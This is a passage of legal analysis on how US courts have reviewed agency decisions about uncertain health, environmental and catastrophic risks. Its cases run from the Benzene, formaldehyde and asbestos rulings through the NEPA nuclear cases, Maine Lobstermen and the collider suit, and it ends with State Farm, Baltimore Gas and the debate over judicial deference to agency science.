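Before the decision, OSHA had refused to prepare quantitative risk assessments. Afterward, it adopted a four-step process, according to *Statutory Authority for Regulating Carcinogens*, an appendix to a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. OSHA first determines that the hazard poses a significant risk, and then that regulation can reduce that risk. Next it sets the limit as low as is feasible, and finally it looks for the cheapest way to meet the limit. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, Stevens and the four Benzene dissenters held that OSHA need not also weigh costs against benefits.

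*Benzene and leukemia* (1987) also provided better data, from exposed workers whose doses researchers had reconstructed from old air samples. Workers with a total dose below 40 ppm-years (for example, 10 ppm for less than four years) died of leukaemia at about the normal rate. The rate was 3.2 times normal between 40 and 199 ppm-years, about 12 times normal in the next group, and 66 times normal in the most exposed group. A 45-year career at 10 ppm comes to 450 ppm-years, which falls in the highest group, while the same career at 1 ppm comes to 45, which falls in the 40–199 group.

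OSHA now estimated that 45 years at 10 ppm would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times Stevens's upper marker of 1 per 1,000. It still predicted 10 per 1,000 at 1 ppm, as The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) notes, but went no lower because of feasibility. OSHA's *Benzene* (1987), which lasted, set the limit at 1 ppm, the figure the Court had rejected, and added a short-term limit of 5 ppm.

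Because of the delay, about 9,600 workers were exposed to 1 to 10 ppm and another 370 to more than 10 ppm, according to *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation* of benzene. OSHA had been right about benzene in 1978, but under its policy it would have set the same limit for a carcinogen that was harmless at 10 ppm.

### Formaldehyde foam

Courts have been stricter still under two statutes that require the agency to find an "unreasonable risk" and to support its rule with substantial evidence. In April 1982 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned urea-formaldehyde foam insulation from homes and schools because the foam gives off formaldehyde gas. The Commission used measurements from 1,164 homes with the foam to estimate an average formaldehyde level of 0.08 ppm over nine years. The average in 103 homes without the foam was 0.03 ppm. A laboratory had found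 nasal cancer in rats exposed to much higher levels. The Commission used a computer model to predict from these data that someone who spent 16 hours a day in a home with the foam for nine years would have an extra cancer risk of between 0 and 51 in a million.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, vacated the ban. In *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission*, Chief Judge Charles Clark (1983) found that many of the measured homes belonged to people who had complained about the foam, so the measurements didn't represent the average home. That criticism seems right, and the Commission had no answer to it.

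Clark's treatment of the cancer evidence is less convincing. He held that it was "not good science" to base a precise estimate on one experiment with 240 rats, which had breathed about 14 ppm. Roughly 100 of those rats developed tumours, so the experiment measured the tumour rate at that dose to within about six percentage points. As with the hypothetical solvent, the main uncertainty came from extrapolating from rats at a high dose to people at a low one, 0.08 ppm in this case.

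The industry also relied on eleven studies covering about 10,000 workers, none of which found a significant excess of cancer. But an added risk of 51 in a million would produce about half a case among 10,000 people, too small an excess for any study to detect. Workers may have breathed more formaldehyde than householders, so the studies are evidence against a large risk, but they provide little evidence against one as small as the Commission estimated.

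The Commission had also found that the foam irritated people's eyes, noses and throats. It had investigated 350 homes, and a National Academy of Sciences committee had advised that "somewhat less than 20%" of people might react even below 0.25 ppm. Clark rejected the irritation finding as well, because the Commission had not estimated how likely irritation was at the levels the foam produced.

After Benzene, agencies had good reason to offer a number, but here the judges could attack it. The court never decided whether 51 in a million would have been enough. Clark also did not need to decide the industry's argument that an upper limit cannot show a risk to be "more likely than not" significant. The CPSC unsuccessfully asked for a rehearing, citing factual and legal errors. In 2004 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified formaldehyde as a human carcinogen, though that doesn't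 show that the Commission's estimate was right.

### The asbestos ban

In 1989 EPA banned almost all asbestos products under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The statute let EPA act against an unreasonable risk, but only with the "least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. The rule had taken ten years, and manufacturers called it "the death penalty" (Nakayama, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1992). The Fifth Circuit vacated most of the ban in October 1991, although nobody doubted that asbestos dust kills people. The surviving part covered only products that nobody was making, importing or processing when EPA issued the rule (Environmental Law Reporter, *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, 1991).

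EPA expected the asbestos ban to save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 after discounting future lives, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life, but the cost per life varied widely by product. Judge Jerry Smith noted that banning asbestos pipe would save three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each. Banning shingles would cost $23 million to $34 million and save about a third of one statistical life. For comparison, Smith wrote that more than a dozen Americans would die from swallowing toothpicks over the same 13 years.

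He held that EPA had compared a complete ban with existing controls and had not properly costed the milder measures in between. EPA had also given too little weight to the dangers of substitutes, including the possibility that asbestos-free brakes would cause more road deaths. It had estimated some exposures by analogy with other activities, without letting the public comment on the method. Nakayama defended the decision as a check on wasteful regulation. But EPA never again used the original Act to ban a chemical already on the market, according to Rothschild (2024), and some of its staff blamed the Act's cost-benefit requirement.

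### What Congress could fix

The agencies lost these cases for different kinds of reasons, which matter because Congress can rewrite a statute more easily than it can change how judges think about science:

| Case | The statute's wording | The substantial-evidence test | The judges' own views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene | "Safe" implies a finding of significant risk | Minor role: Stevens said he rejected no factual finding | Small risks from thousands of chemicals do not justify huge costs |
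| *Gulf South* | "Unreasonable" calls for some idea of how likely injury is | Complaint homes cannot show an average | One rat study is too little for a precise estimate |
| *Corrosion Proof Fittings* | "Least burdensome" means ruling out milder measures | EPA had not properly assessed alternatives or substitutes | Tens of millions of dollars per life is too much |

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. EPA must now decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, EPA must regulate the chemical strictly enough that the risk is no longer unreasonable. EPA still has to consider costs and alternatives when it chooses between restrictions, but it no longer has to choose the "least burdensome" one. In 2024, EPA used the amended Act to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that companies still imported, and industry groups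 also challenged that rule in the Fifth Circuit.

The amendment removed the main statutory basis for *Corrosion Proof Fittings* but kept the substantial-evidence test, so a judge who shared Clark's view of single animal studies could still rule against EPA.

### A risk that passes *Ethyl* and fails Benzene

*Ethyl* and *Benzene* interpret different statutes, so both can be good law. They differ mainly in how they treat doubt about whether a danger is real. Under *Ethyl*, a grave enough harm could make up for that doubt, whereas the *Benzene* plurality required the agency to show first that a significant risk probably exists, however severe the possible harm.

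Suppose that 100,000 factory workers handle a new resin. Nobody has shown that it harms people at any dose, but a respectable theory holds that it slowly destroys the liver, and scientists put the chance that the theory is right at 20%. If the theory is right, the resin will kill 1 worker in 100, or 1,000 in all; otherwise it will kill none.

An agency could restrict the resin under a statute that uses the word "endanger", because a 20% chance of 1,000 deaths is a serious threat and the agency would be relying on a reasoned theory rather than a hunch. But the agency would probably lose under the plurality's test, because there is an 80% chance that the resin poses no risk. Stevens's allowance for conservative assumptions probably wouldn't help, since he offered it for interpreting data about carcinogens, and nobody knows whether the resin is harmful.

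The agency's best reply is that a 20% chance of a 1 in 100 risk gives each worker a 1 in 500 chance of death, which is twice Stevens's upper marker. The plurality didn't consider this argument, and it is a reasonable way to think about risk. But it would let an agency win on a theory that is probably false, which is hard to reconcile with making the agency prove that a significant risk is more likely than not. If scientists instead put the chance that the theory is right at 60%, the agency's finding on the resin would pass both tests.

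## Worst-case assumptions and catastrophes of low probability

Any harm from lead, benzene or the hypothetical resin happens gradually. Other dangers come from a single event that has never happened and probably never will, but would be a disaster if it did. American courts have mostly dealt with such events in cases about nuclear power, under a statute that requires agencies to study dangers but does not require them to prevent those dangers.

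The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as licensing a reactor. The agency can skip the full statement if a shorter assessment finds no significant impact. An agency that has properly described a danger may still go ahead with the action. It does not have to discuss events that are "remote and speculative", and the nuclear cases are largely about which events fit that description.

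### The worst reactor accident

In the early 1970s, Duke Power wanted to build two reactors about 17 miles from Charlotte, North Carolina. The Atomic Energy Commission sorted possible accidents into nine classes. In a Class 9 accident, every safety system fails at once and the radioactive core is exposed to the air. The Commission's impact statement included no detailed study of such an accident. It said only that the consequences "could be severe" but the probability was so small that the risk was extremely low.

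A local group sued, and the D.C. Circuit accepted the brief treatment. In *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), Judge Howard Markey wrote that the group had confused the size of the damage with the risk. He said an agency had to consider both probability and consequences, but that some events are so improbable that they are "almost totally unworthy of consideration".

A 1957 Commission report put the chance of a major accident between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion per reactor per year, though some of the experts declined to give a number. It estimated up to 3,400 deaths from an accident at a reactor one-seventh the size of one of Duke's. At that death toll, two of the smaller reactors running for 40 years would cause between 0.0003 and 2.7 expected deaths (the higher figure is 80 × 3,400 ÷ 100,000). The group had not disputed the finding of low probability or the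 method behind it, so the court did not have to decide which end of the range was right.

That makes *Carolina* a weak precedent on how improbable an event must be before an agency may ignore it, but courts relied on it anyway. Wright cited it in *Ethyl* for the "reasonable limits" on trading probability against severity, and the D.C. Circuit soon said it was "well settled" that regulators need not consider the environmental effects of Class 9 accidents.

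### Limerick and the missing finding

Experts then became less confident in reactor safety. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 indicated that severe accidents were a greater risk than people had thought, and in March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor licensing, began requiring impact statements to cover severe accidents.

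The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's environmental impact statement for the Limerick nuclear plant, 25 miles from Philadelphia, covered severe accidents but left out design changes that could make them less harmful, such as filtered vents on the containment building. The commission had announced in a general policy statement that individual licensing cases were the wrong place to discuss such changes.

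The Third Circuit rejected this. Judge Edward Becker (1989) held that a policy statement could not replace careful study, especially when the harm from an accident depends on how many people live nearby. The NRC's lawyers argued that severe accidents were remote and speculative in any case, but the NRC itself had never made that finding, and Becker would not make it for the agency. He also thought such a finding would be hard to defend, since the NRC had spent $50 million studying these accidents. One commissioner had pointed out that the NRC had estimated the chance of another accident at least as bad as Three Mile Island within 20 years at "50-50".

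Whether an accident counts as remote also depends on how many plants one considers. The NRC's goal was to keep the chance of a large core melt at any one plant below 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, a hundred plants running for 20 years would have about an 18% chance of at least one melt. The court did not say what probability would be low enough to count as remote, and the NRC afterwards asked its staff to explore definitions of "remote and speculative".

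### Sabotage, terrorism and risks without numbers

The Limerick statement also left out sabotage, because the NRC said that estimating its probability was beyond the state of the art. Becker accepted this omission. The challengers' expert counted at least eleven acts of insider sabotage between 1971 and 1981, but the challengers had not proposed a method for using such incidents to assess the risk. Becker did not want to send the case back to the NRC for a "standardless proceeding". Judge Anthony Scirica dissented, saying that no statute, regulation or precedent allowed the NRC to ignore a risk because it could not quantify it.

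In 2006 the Ninth Circuit agreed with Scirica in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC*. The NRC had licensed a storage site for used fuel at the Diablo Canyon plant in California and refused to consider the environmental effects of a terrorist attack there. The agency argued that an attack was too remote from the licensing decision and that nobody could calculate the probability of one.

The court found the first argument hard to reconcile with the NRC's "top to bottom" security review after the attacks of September 11. It rejected the second, reasoning that an agency can describe likely methods of attack, the weak points of a site and how much radiation might escape without knowing how likely an attack is. The NRC had already done this when it required plants to prepare for an imagined attack with a specified number of attackers, weapons and tactics.

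The Ninth Circuit's view is more persuasive than Becker's, because an agency that cannot quantify a risk has no basis for calling it small. But the Third Circuit did not follow the Ninth in 2009, when New Jersey wanted the NRC to study an air attack on the Oyster Creek plant as part of its relicensing. Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) criticized the Third Circuit for holding that the effects of an attack were too remote for the relicensing to count as their cause.

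### Both sides of the scale

*New York v. NRC* concerned the storage and disposal of used nuclear fuel, which stays dangerous for longer than anyone can plan for. In 2010 the NRC found that a permanent underground repository would be available "when necessary", and that until then plants could safely store fuel on site for 60 years after their licences expired, up from 30. The government had just abandoned its only candidate site, Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

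Chief Judge David Sentelle (2012), in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found three gaps:

- The NRC had not considered what would happen if no repository was ever built. It had "reasonable assurance" that one would be, which Sentelle called "a far cry" from finding failure remote and speculative.
- It had inferred from the harmlessness of past leaks that future leaks would be harmless too. Sentelle replied that the earlier leaks might have been harmless because of local conditions or "sheer luck".
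- It had studied how likely a fire in a storage pool was, but not what a fire would do.

The NRC said a pool fire was so improbable that no consequences could outweigh the low probability. But nobody can know this without estimating the consequences. If the chance of a fire is one in a million, a fire that kills 100 people adds 0.0001 expected deaths, and one that kills 100,000 adds 0.1. Sentelle held that an agency may leave out the consequences only when the probability is "effectively zero". Otherwise it must examine both the probability and the consequences. It may then conclude that the combined risk is insignificant, and courts will defer to that judgment.

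This is much stricter than *Carolina*, at least as courts had come to use it. It also gives the agency a reason to be candid, because a finding that a risk is small is easier to defend if the agency has examined the risk rather than dismissed it.

### The rise and fall of the worst-case duty

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that wrote the general NEPA regulations, adopted a stricter rule for agencies that lacked important information and could not get it. For a few years, an agency that still wanted to proceed had to prepare a "worst case analysis" and say how probable the worst case was. The Council later gave the example of a power plant whose cooling system might suck in an unknown number of young fish. The agency would have to discuss the possible loss of the whole fishery as well as milder, more likely outcomes.

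According to McChesney (1983), in *CEQ's "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, the Fifth Circuit was the first appeals court to interpret the rule. The Army Corps of Engineers had approved a port for supertankers at Galveston, Texas, without analysing what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo of oil. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1982), the trial judge in the Southern District of Texas excused the omission. The Fifth Circuit reversed him in *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983) and set aside the permits, because a large spill in an estuary was the kind of uncertain disaster that the rule covered.

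Critics of the worst-case analysis rule complained that an agency could always imagine something worse. In 1986 the Council on Environmental Quality replaced it with a rule that required agencies to summarize the credible scientific evidence. Agencies still had to discuss low-probability catastrophes, but only if the analysis had credible scientific support and was not "pure conjecture".

The Ninth Circuit nevertheless demanded a worst-case analysis of a proposed ski resort in Washington State, partly because nobody knew how badly it would affect a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* in May 1989. Justice Stevens, who had written the Benzene plurality, explained that NEPA had never required such an analysis and that the Council on Environmental Quality had good reason to drop the requirement. *Robertson v. Methow Valley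 Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* points out that the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled more than ten million gallons of oil in Alaska five weeks before the ruling. The spill overwhelmed the clean-up effort, which is some evidence that the old requirement to analyze the worst case was useful.

After *Methow Valley*, agencies tried to describe any study of an improbable disaster as a worst-case analysis. When the NRC did so at Diablo Canyon, the Ninth Circuit answered that the agency was confusing the severity of an outcome with the improbability of an event. "Worst case" describes how bad an outcome is compared with the other possible outcomes. The challengers wanted the NRC to study the range of likely results of an attack, whereas a worst-case analysis would have looked at the most extreme one.

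NEPA now requires less than it did when these cases were decided. Since 2023 the statute itself has referred to "reasonably foreseeable" effects. In 2025 the Council withdrew its regulations, and the Supreme Court, in *Seven County*, told judges to defer more to agencies about what to study.

### From studying a danger to restricting an activity

When an agency loses a NEPA case, it usually has to write more and wait longer. After Limerick, NRC staff studied the design changes that had been omitted and found nothing that substantially altered their earlier evaluation. In *San Luis Obispo Mothers v. NRC* (Thomas 2011), the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to the new Diablo Canyon assessment, and the D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the NRC's second fuel-storage study.

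*New York v. NRC* therefore should not be read to let an agency ban an activity merely because its chance of disaster is above zero. Courts can set a low threshold for studying a danger because a study costs relatively little. An agency's power to restrict an activity comes from a different statute and depends on that statute's wording. Chief Judge Charles Clark, who sat on the Fifth Circuit panel in *Sigler*, also wrote the *Gulf South* opinion against the formaldehyde foam ban that year. Requiring an agency to consider a disaster it cannot measure is consistent with refusing to let it ban a product on similar evidence.

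The Endangered Species Act combines the two kinds of law. Before a federal agency licenses a fishery, the National Marine Fisheries Service must write a "biological opinion" on whether the fishery is "not likely to jeopardize" a protected species. The opinion is formally advisory, but officials who ignore it risk civil and criminal penalties, so an unfavorable opinion can lead to a fishery's closure.

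### Lobster gear and the right whale

By 2022, about 368 North Atlantic right whales were left. Most die from ship strikes or entanglement in fishing gear. Only two deaths documented between 2010 and 2018 could be traced to U.S. gear, but most entanglements cannot be traced to any country, and researchers estimate that fewer than half of the carcasses are found.

The Service filled the gaps with pessimistic assumptions. It assigned half of the untraced and unseen deaths to American fisheries and concluded that the federal lobster and crab fisheries killed about 46 whales a decade. It used worst-case values to project the whale population and admitted that its model "very likely" overestimated the chance of decline. It told critics that it had to give whales the "benefit of the doubt" because a 1979 congressional committee report said so. The Service still avoided a finding of jeopardy by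 counting on future restrictions, the first of which would cost lobstermen $50 million to $90 million over six years.

In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the lobstermen. Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that "likely" means more likely than not, and that a statute requiring the "best" available data does not allow an agency to use the most pessimistic. He reasoned that Congress had softened the Endangered Species Act in 1979, after the Supreme Court stopped a $100 million dam to save a small fish, and that it would make little sense to restore the earlier strictness on the basis of a committee report. Ginsburg wrote that Congress says so when it wants precaution, as it did when it told EPA to set air-quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

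Ginsburg also argued that "worst-case scenarios lie on all sides". The lobster fishery could close for good, and thousands of people could lose their jobs. This is a fair objection to treating pessimism as neutral, though it doesn't show which way Congress wanted the Service to err.

Ginsburg was less fair in calling the figure of 46 a "staggering departure" from the two documented deaths. Two was a minimum, because it counted only the whales that somebody had found and traced. Still, the assumption that half of the other deaths were American had little evidence to support it, since most of the recent traced deaths had occurred in Canada. Ginsburg did not decide whether the assumption was unreasonable. Nobody could tell what the Service would have assumed without its rule of favouring whales, so the court vacated the biological opinion for those fisheries. It left the gear restrictions in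 force while the Service reconsidered them.

*Turning Tides*, a critique of the decision, says it prevents the Service from using predictive models to assess jeopardy. That seems too strong, because Ginsburg said that courts would still defer to scientifically defensible predictions. His treatment of "brute uncertainty" matters more under deep uncertainty. When the Service cannot attach even rough probabilities to the outcomes, he wrote, it must disregard the effect. In practice, complete ignorance then favours the fishery. But Ginsburg took this default from the Service's own regulations, which covered only effects that were "reasonably certain to occur", so it does not automatically apply under other statutes.

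### How this fits with *Ethyl*

The D.C. Circuit decided both cases, and Ginsburg did not mention *Ethyl*. The decisions are compatible, mainly because the statutes use different words. Wright held that "endanger" covers a harm that is less than probable if it is grave enough, and Ginsburg held that "likely" does not cover such a harm.

*Ethyl* is about how large a risk must be before the agency can act, while *Maine Lobstermen* is largely about how the agency may estimate that risk. Suppose three equally credible models put the chance that a new industrial process will cause a disaster at 1%, 5% and 30%. Under an "endanger" statute, the agency could report all three and explain why even 5% is too much for a disaster of that size. If it reported only the 30% figure as its best scientific estimate, a court following Ginsburg would probably object, unless the statute called for a margin of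 safety. Under a statute that says "likely", the agency would lose even if it relied on the 30% model.

*Maine Lobstermen* is harder to reconcile with Stevens's allowance for conservative assumptions in *Benzene*. Much of Ginsburg's opinion rests on the text of the Endangered Species Act, and an agency will argue that he was interpreting only that Act. But his argument that Congress must speak clearly before an agency can adopt a worst-case assumption is broader, and Bosshardt, in *The Endangered Species Act and the Precautionary Principle*, thinks the decision "has legs".

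### Suing to stop a particle collider

In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that the European laboratory CERN had built near Geneva. They feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. They argued mainly that the US Department of Energy had helped pay for the collider without preparing an adequate study under NEPA.

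Courts rejected challenges to the Large Hadron Collider without deciding the scientific dispute over its safety. In *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, the trial judge held that the American contribution, less than a tenth of the construction cost, was too small to make the collider a major federal action. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010 because the plaintiff, Walter Wagner, lacked standing. It found that his fear was speculative and that an American impact statement would not have stopped a European experiment. Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint that year, holding that the complainant had to explain coherently how the feared disaster could happen, however large it might be.

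In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson asked what a court should have done if it had reached the merits. A judge cannot check the physics, and almost everyone who can is a physicist with some interest in seeing the experiment run. The reasons for thinking the collider safe had also changed. In 1999 physicists reviewing an American collider said that such machines were far too weak to make black holes. Others then calculated that the new collider might make them if space has extra dimensions. In 2003 CERN's reviewers answered that any black holes would evaporate at once, through a process that nobody had observed. By 2008 physicists had argued in detail that the collider was safe even if black holes did not evaporate, because cosmic rays strike dense stars with even more energy and those stars still exist.

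The last argument was better than the one about evaporation because it relied on observations instead of an untested prediction. One can still read this history as a series of excuses for a conclusion that nobody was willing to give up, but people should expect safety arguments to change as physicists learn more. The important test is whether the new arguments depend on fewer doubtful assumptions.

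Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg put the underlying problem into a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

An expert's estimate usually covers only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. The total chance is then about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

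Wright's formula from *Ethyl* gives strange results here. If 100 expected victims are enough to justify regulation, as in the earlier example, an agency could stop an experiment that threatened all 6.7 billion people alive in 2008 once the chance of disaster passed 1 in 67 million. The expert's estimate of one in a billion is below that threshold, but the corrected figure is above it. The correction depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure, for which nobody has any evidence. An agency could use similar guesses to justify stopping almost any new experiment, so courts would have to rely mainly on Wright's "reasonable limits" and his rule against "wild guesses" to restrain it.

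Johnson suggested that judges look at things they are better able to assess: how settled the underlying theory is, how likely the experts are to have made mistakes, whether they looked hard for problems, and whether their jobs or loyalties could have influenced them. This is sensible, but it helps a judge decide how far to trust a safety argument, not how dangerous the experiment is. If the safety review is weak, the natural remedy is a better one by people who do not work for the laboratory. Where there is a duty to study the risk, a judge with authority over the experiment could reasonably delay it until that review is done. To stop the experiment permanently, an agency would need the power to restrict it and some positive reason to think the experiment could cause the disaster.

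## How much explanation courts demand when the evidence runs out

Even when a statute lets an agency act on an uncertain danger, the agency must explain its decision well enough to survive arbitrary-and-capricious review. Courts often apply that test as a "hard look", checking the agency's reasoning step by step against the administrative record. This review is awkward under deep uncertainty, because the agency may have to choose even when the record doesn't support one choice over another.

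### The airbag case

The leading case on hard-look review is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to fit new cars with airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to use the belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could leave most of those belts detached. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car safety agency, revoked the order before it took effect, saying it could no longer be confident that the order would save many lives.

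The Court said that a rule would normally be arbitrary if the agency had done any of four things. Applied to the hypothetical solvent ban, they are:

- relying on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider (EPA bans the solvent to help a rival manufacturer)
- entirely failing to consider an important aspect of the problem (EPA ignores the fact that factories will switch to a known carcinogen)
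- offering an explanation that runs counter to the evidence (EPA says that neighbours breathe the solvent, but its own monitors found none)
- reaching a conclusion so implausible that neither a difference in view nor the agency's expertise could explain it

The agency must also show the "rational connection" between its facts and its choice.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts would not work, it could have required airbags, but it never discussed doing so. Five justices also rejected the agency's doubts about the belts because it had overlooked people's inertia, which means that an automatic belt protects them until someone detaches it. Justice Rehnquist, writing for himself and the other three, thought the agency's view of the detachable belts was reasonable. He added that a newly elected President's officials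 may properly reassess what a rule is worth.

NHTSA had defended itself by pointing to uncertainty. The Supreme Court accepted that data often fail to settle a question and that the agency must then use its judgment, but it held that an agency may not "merely recite the terms 'substantial uncertainty'". The agency has to explain what it doesn't know and why that supports its choice. The Court also held that revoking a safety standard gets the same review as adopting one, so an agency must give reasons for either.

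### Should judges study the science?

The Court in *State Farm* assumed that judges can follow an agency's technical reasoning well enough to find gaps in it. Seven years earlier, two judges in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl* majority had disagreed about whether judges could do this.

Chief Judge David Bazelon wrote that review of mathematical and scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" is "dangerously unreliable". He wanted courts to concentrate on procedure. If an agency had to disclose its evidence, hear from critics and answer them, other scientists and the public could find the mistakes judges would miss.

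Judge Harold Leventhal replied that Congress can safely give agencies broad powers only because courts check how they use them. He summed up his position as "Restraint, yes, abdication, no." Judges should not decide the scientific questions themselves, but to provide that check they have to learn enough of the technical background to tell whether the agency reasoned sensibly.

A lecture published by the D.C. Bar calls the disagreement between Bazelon and Leventhal "the debate of the decade". The Supreme Court rejected Bazelon's side in 1978, when it reversed a decision he had written and held in *Vermont Yankee* that courts may not add procedures, such as cross-examination, to those Congress requires. Leventhal's approach survived, and the Court's approach in *State Farm* is close to it.

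The cases in the earlier sections give each judge some support. In his *Ethyl* dissent, Wilkey found a real weakness in EPA's use of its blood surveys, which a judge who checked only procedure might have missed. But in *Gulf South*, Judge Clark dismissed a fairly precise rat experiment as too small, which is the kind of error Bazelon feared.

### Changed positions and unanswered comments

Agencies often change their minds about a risk, particularly after an election. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) sets the rule for such changes. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then began treating them as indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change five to four. It held that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing policy and give good reasons for the new one, but doesn't have to prove that the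 new policy is better than the old. The agency must give a more detailed explanation if the new policy contradicts its earlier factual findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

Suppose EPA finds that a solvent endangers the public and bans it, and four years later new officials lift the ban. If the statute leaves them the choice, they could say that they accept the evidence but are less willing to restrict industry because of a rat study. But if they say that people living near the source breathe much less of the solvent than EPA had found, they have to explain what was wrong with the earlier measurements.

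*Fox* also helps agencies that lack data. The FCC had no study showing that one swear word harms children, and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that nobody could run a controlled trial that deliberately exposed some children to indecent broadcasts. He distinguished data that an agency can "readily" obtain from "the unobtainable". Wright had made a similar point in *Ethyl* about testing large doses of lead on people.

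The stay in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) shows that an agency can lose even with extensive data. EPA had written a plan to stop pollution in 23 states from drifting into others, and it chose the required controls by comparing their costs with the ozone reductions they would achieve across those states. Commenters asked whether the same controls would still make sense if some states dropped out. Courts in other cases then blocked the plan's legal basis for 12 of the states, which accounted for over 70% of the emissions EPA had planned to address. The Supreme Court suspended the plan, again by five votes to four, because it found that EPA had probably not given a reasoned answer to the comment. EPA had said the plan could continue without some of the states, but it had not explained why the controls would stay the same.

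Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that nobody had raised the objection clearly during the comment period, and that the number of states probably made no difference to EPA's method. If she was right, the Court suspended a major rule over an omission that may not have affected the rule's content. The majority's approach is risky for agencies working under deep uncertainty because they rely on many assumptions they cannot verify. Opponents can list these assumptions in comments and ask what happens if each one is wrong. An agency does not have to prove them all, but it should identify the ones that matter to its conclusion and explicitly answer comments about them.

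### Nuclear waste that never leaks

The Supreme Court was more generous to the agency in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided the same month as *State Farm*. The NRC had drawn up a standard table of the environmental effects of producing and disposing of nuclear fuel so that it would not have to study them again for every new reactor. The table assumed that buried waste would release no radiation once the repository was sealed. According to the Court, the staff believed that the technology to isolate the waste would be developed. No repository existed, and some of the waste would stay dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years.

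Bazelon had written the D.C. Circuit's opinion striking the assumption down. The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor gave three reasons:

1. The assumption had a limited purpose. The NRC used it only to decide whether the effects of fuel would change the outcome for an individual reactor, and it was considering elsewhere whether safe disposal was possible at all.
2. The assumption was one entry in a table that was cautious overall. The NRC also assumed that all the gases in the fuel would escape before the repository closed, which probably overstated the total.
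3. The NRC was making predictions "within its area of special expertise, at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

The third reason is the source of frontier-of-science deference, the extra latitude courts give an agency's predictions within its expertise where the science is unsettled. But the other two limit how far the case extends. The NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty and offset an optimistic assumption with a pessimistic one, so *Baltimore Gas* would give much less support to an agency that hid a doubtful assumption or based a whole ban on it. Courts may also refuse the extra deference when an agency works outside "its area of special expertise." Hammond cites a case in which the Tenth Circuit did so because the Bureau of Land Management had borrowed its economic analysis from other agencies.

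In *Seven County* (2025), the Supreme Court restated the rule more broadly. The federal railway regulator had approved an 88-mile line in Utah to carry crude oil, without fully studying the oil wells and refineries that the line might encourage. The Court held that judges should be "most deferential" when an agency makes "speculative assessments or predictive or scientific judgments", and when it decides what counts as significant. The Court did not repeat O'Connor's first two reasons as conditions. An agency defending a risk finding will quote this passage, though the case concerned NEPA, which only requires agencies to study effects.

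### The case against "super deference"

In 2011 the law professor Emily Hammond, then writing as Emily Hammond Meazell, argued that courts should not use this "super deference" at all. She restates her case in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright* (Hammond 2024), arguing that many lawsuits about bad science are really about policy, and that a court can uncover the policy choice by asking why the agency preferred one study to another. She adds that judges' opinions explain technical records to Congress and the public. She also cites research on EPA's air-quality standards by Elizabeth Fisher, Pasky Pascual and Wendy Wagner, who concluded that court review may have made the agency's science more rigorous over several decades.

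Hammond also thinks super deference is mostly rhetoric. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989), the Supreme Court cited *Baltimore Gas* but examined the disputed studies carefully before upholding the Army Corps of Engineers' decision. She found that lower courts usually do the same. One exception came in 2023, when a trial judge said the Corps was owed "extreme deference" over its choice of models, without showing how the Corps had answered each of EPA's criticisms. Elliott (2021) has urged the Supreme Court to correct the lower courts' oversimplified version of the doctrine.

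When Hammond wrote, the Supreme Court had not relied on the "most deferential" passage since *Marsh*. The Court has since revived it in *Seven County*, so her description of the law may need updating. Her argument about what courts should do is unaffected, and it seems right for most scientific disputes, because an agency that had a reason for choosing a study can easily explain it.

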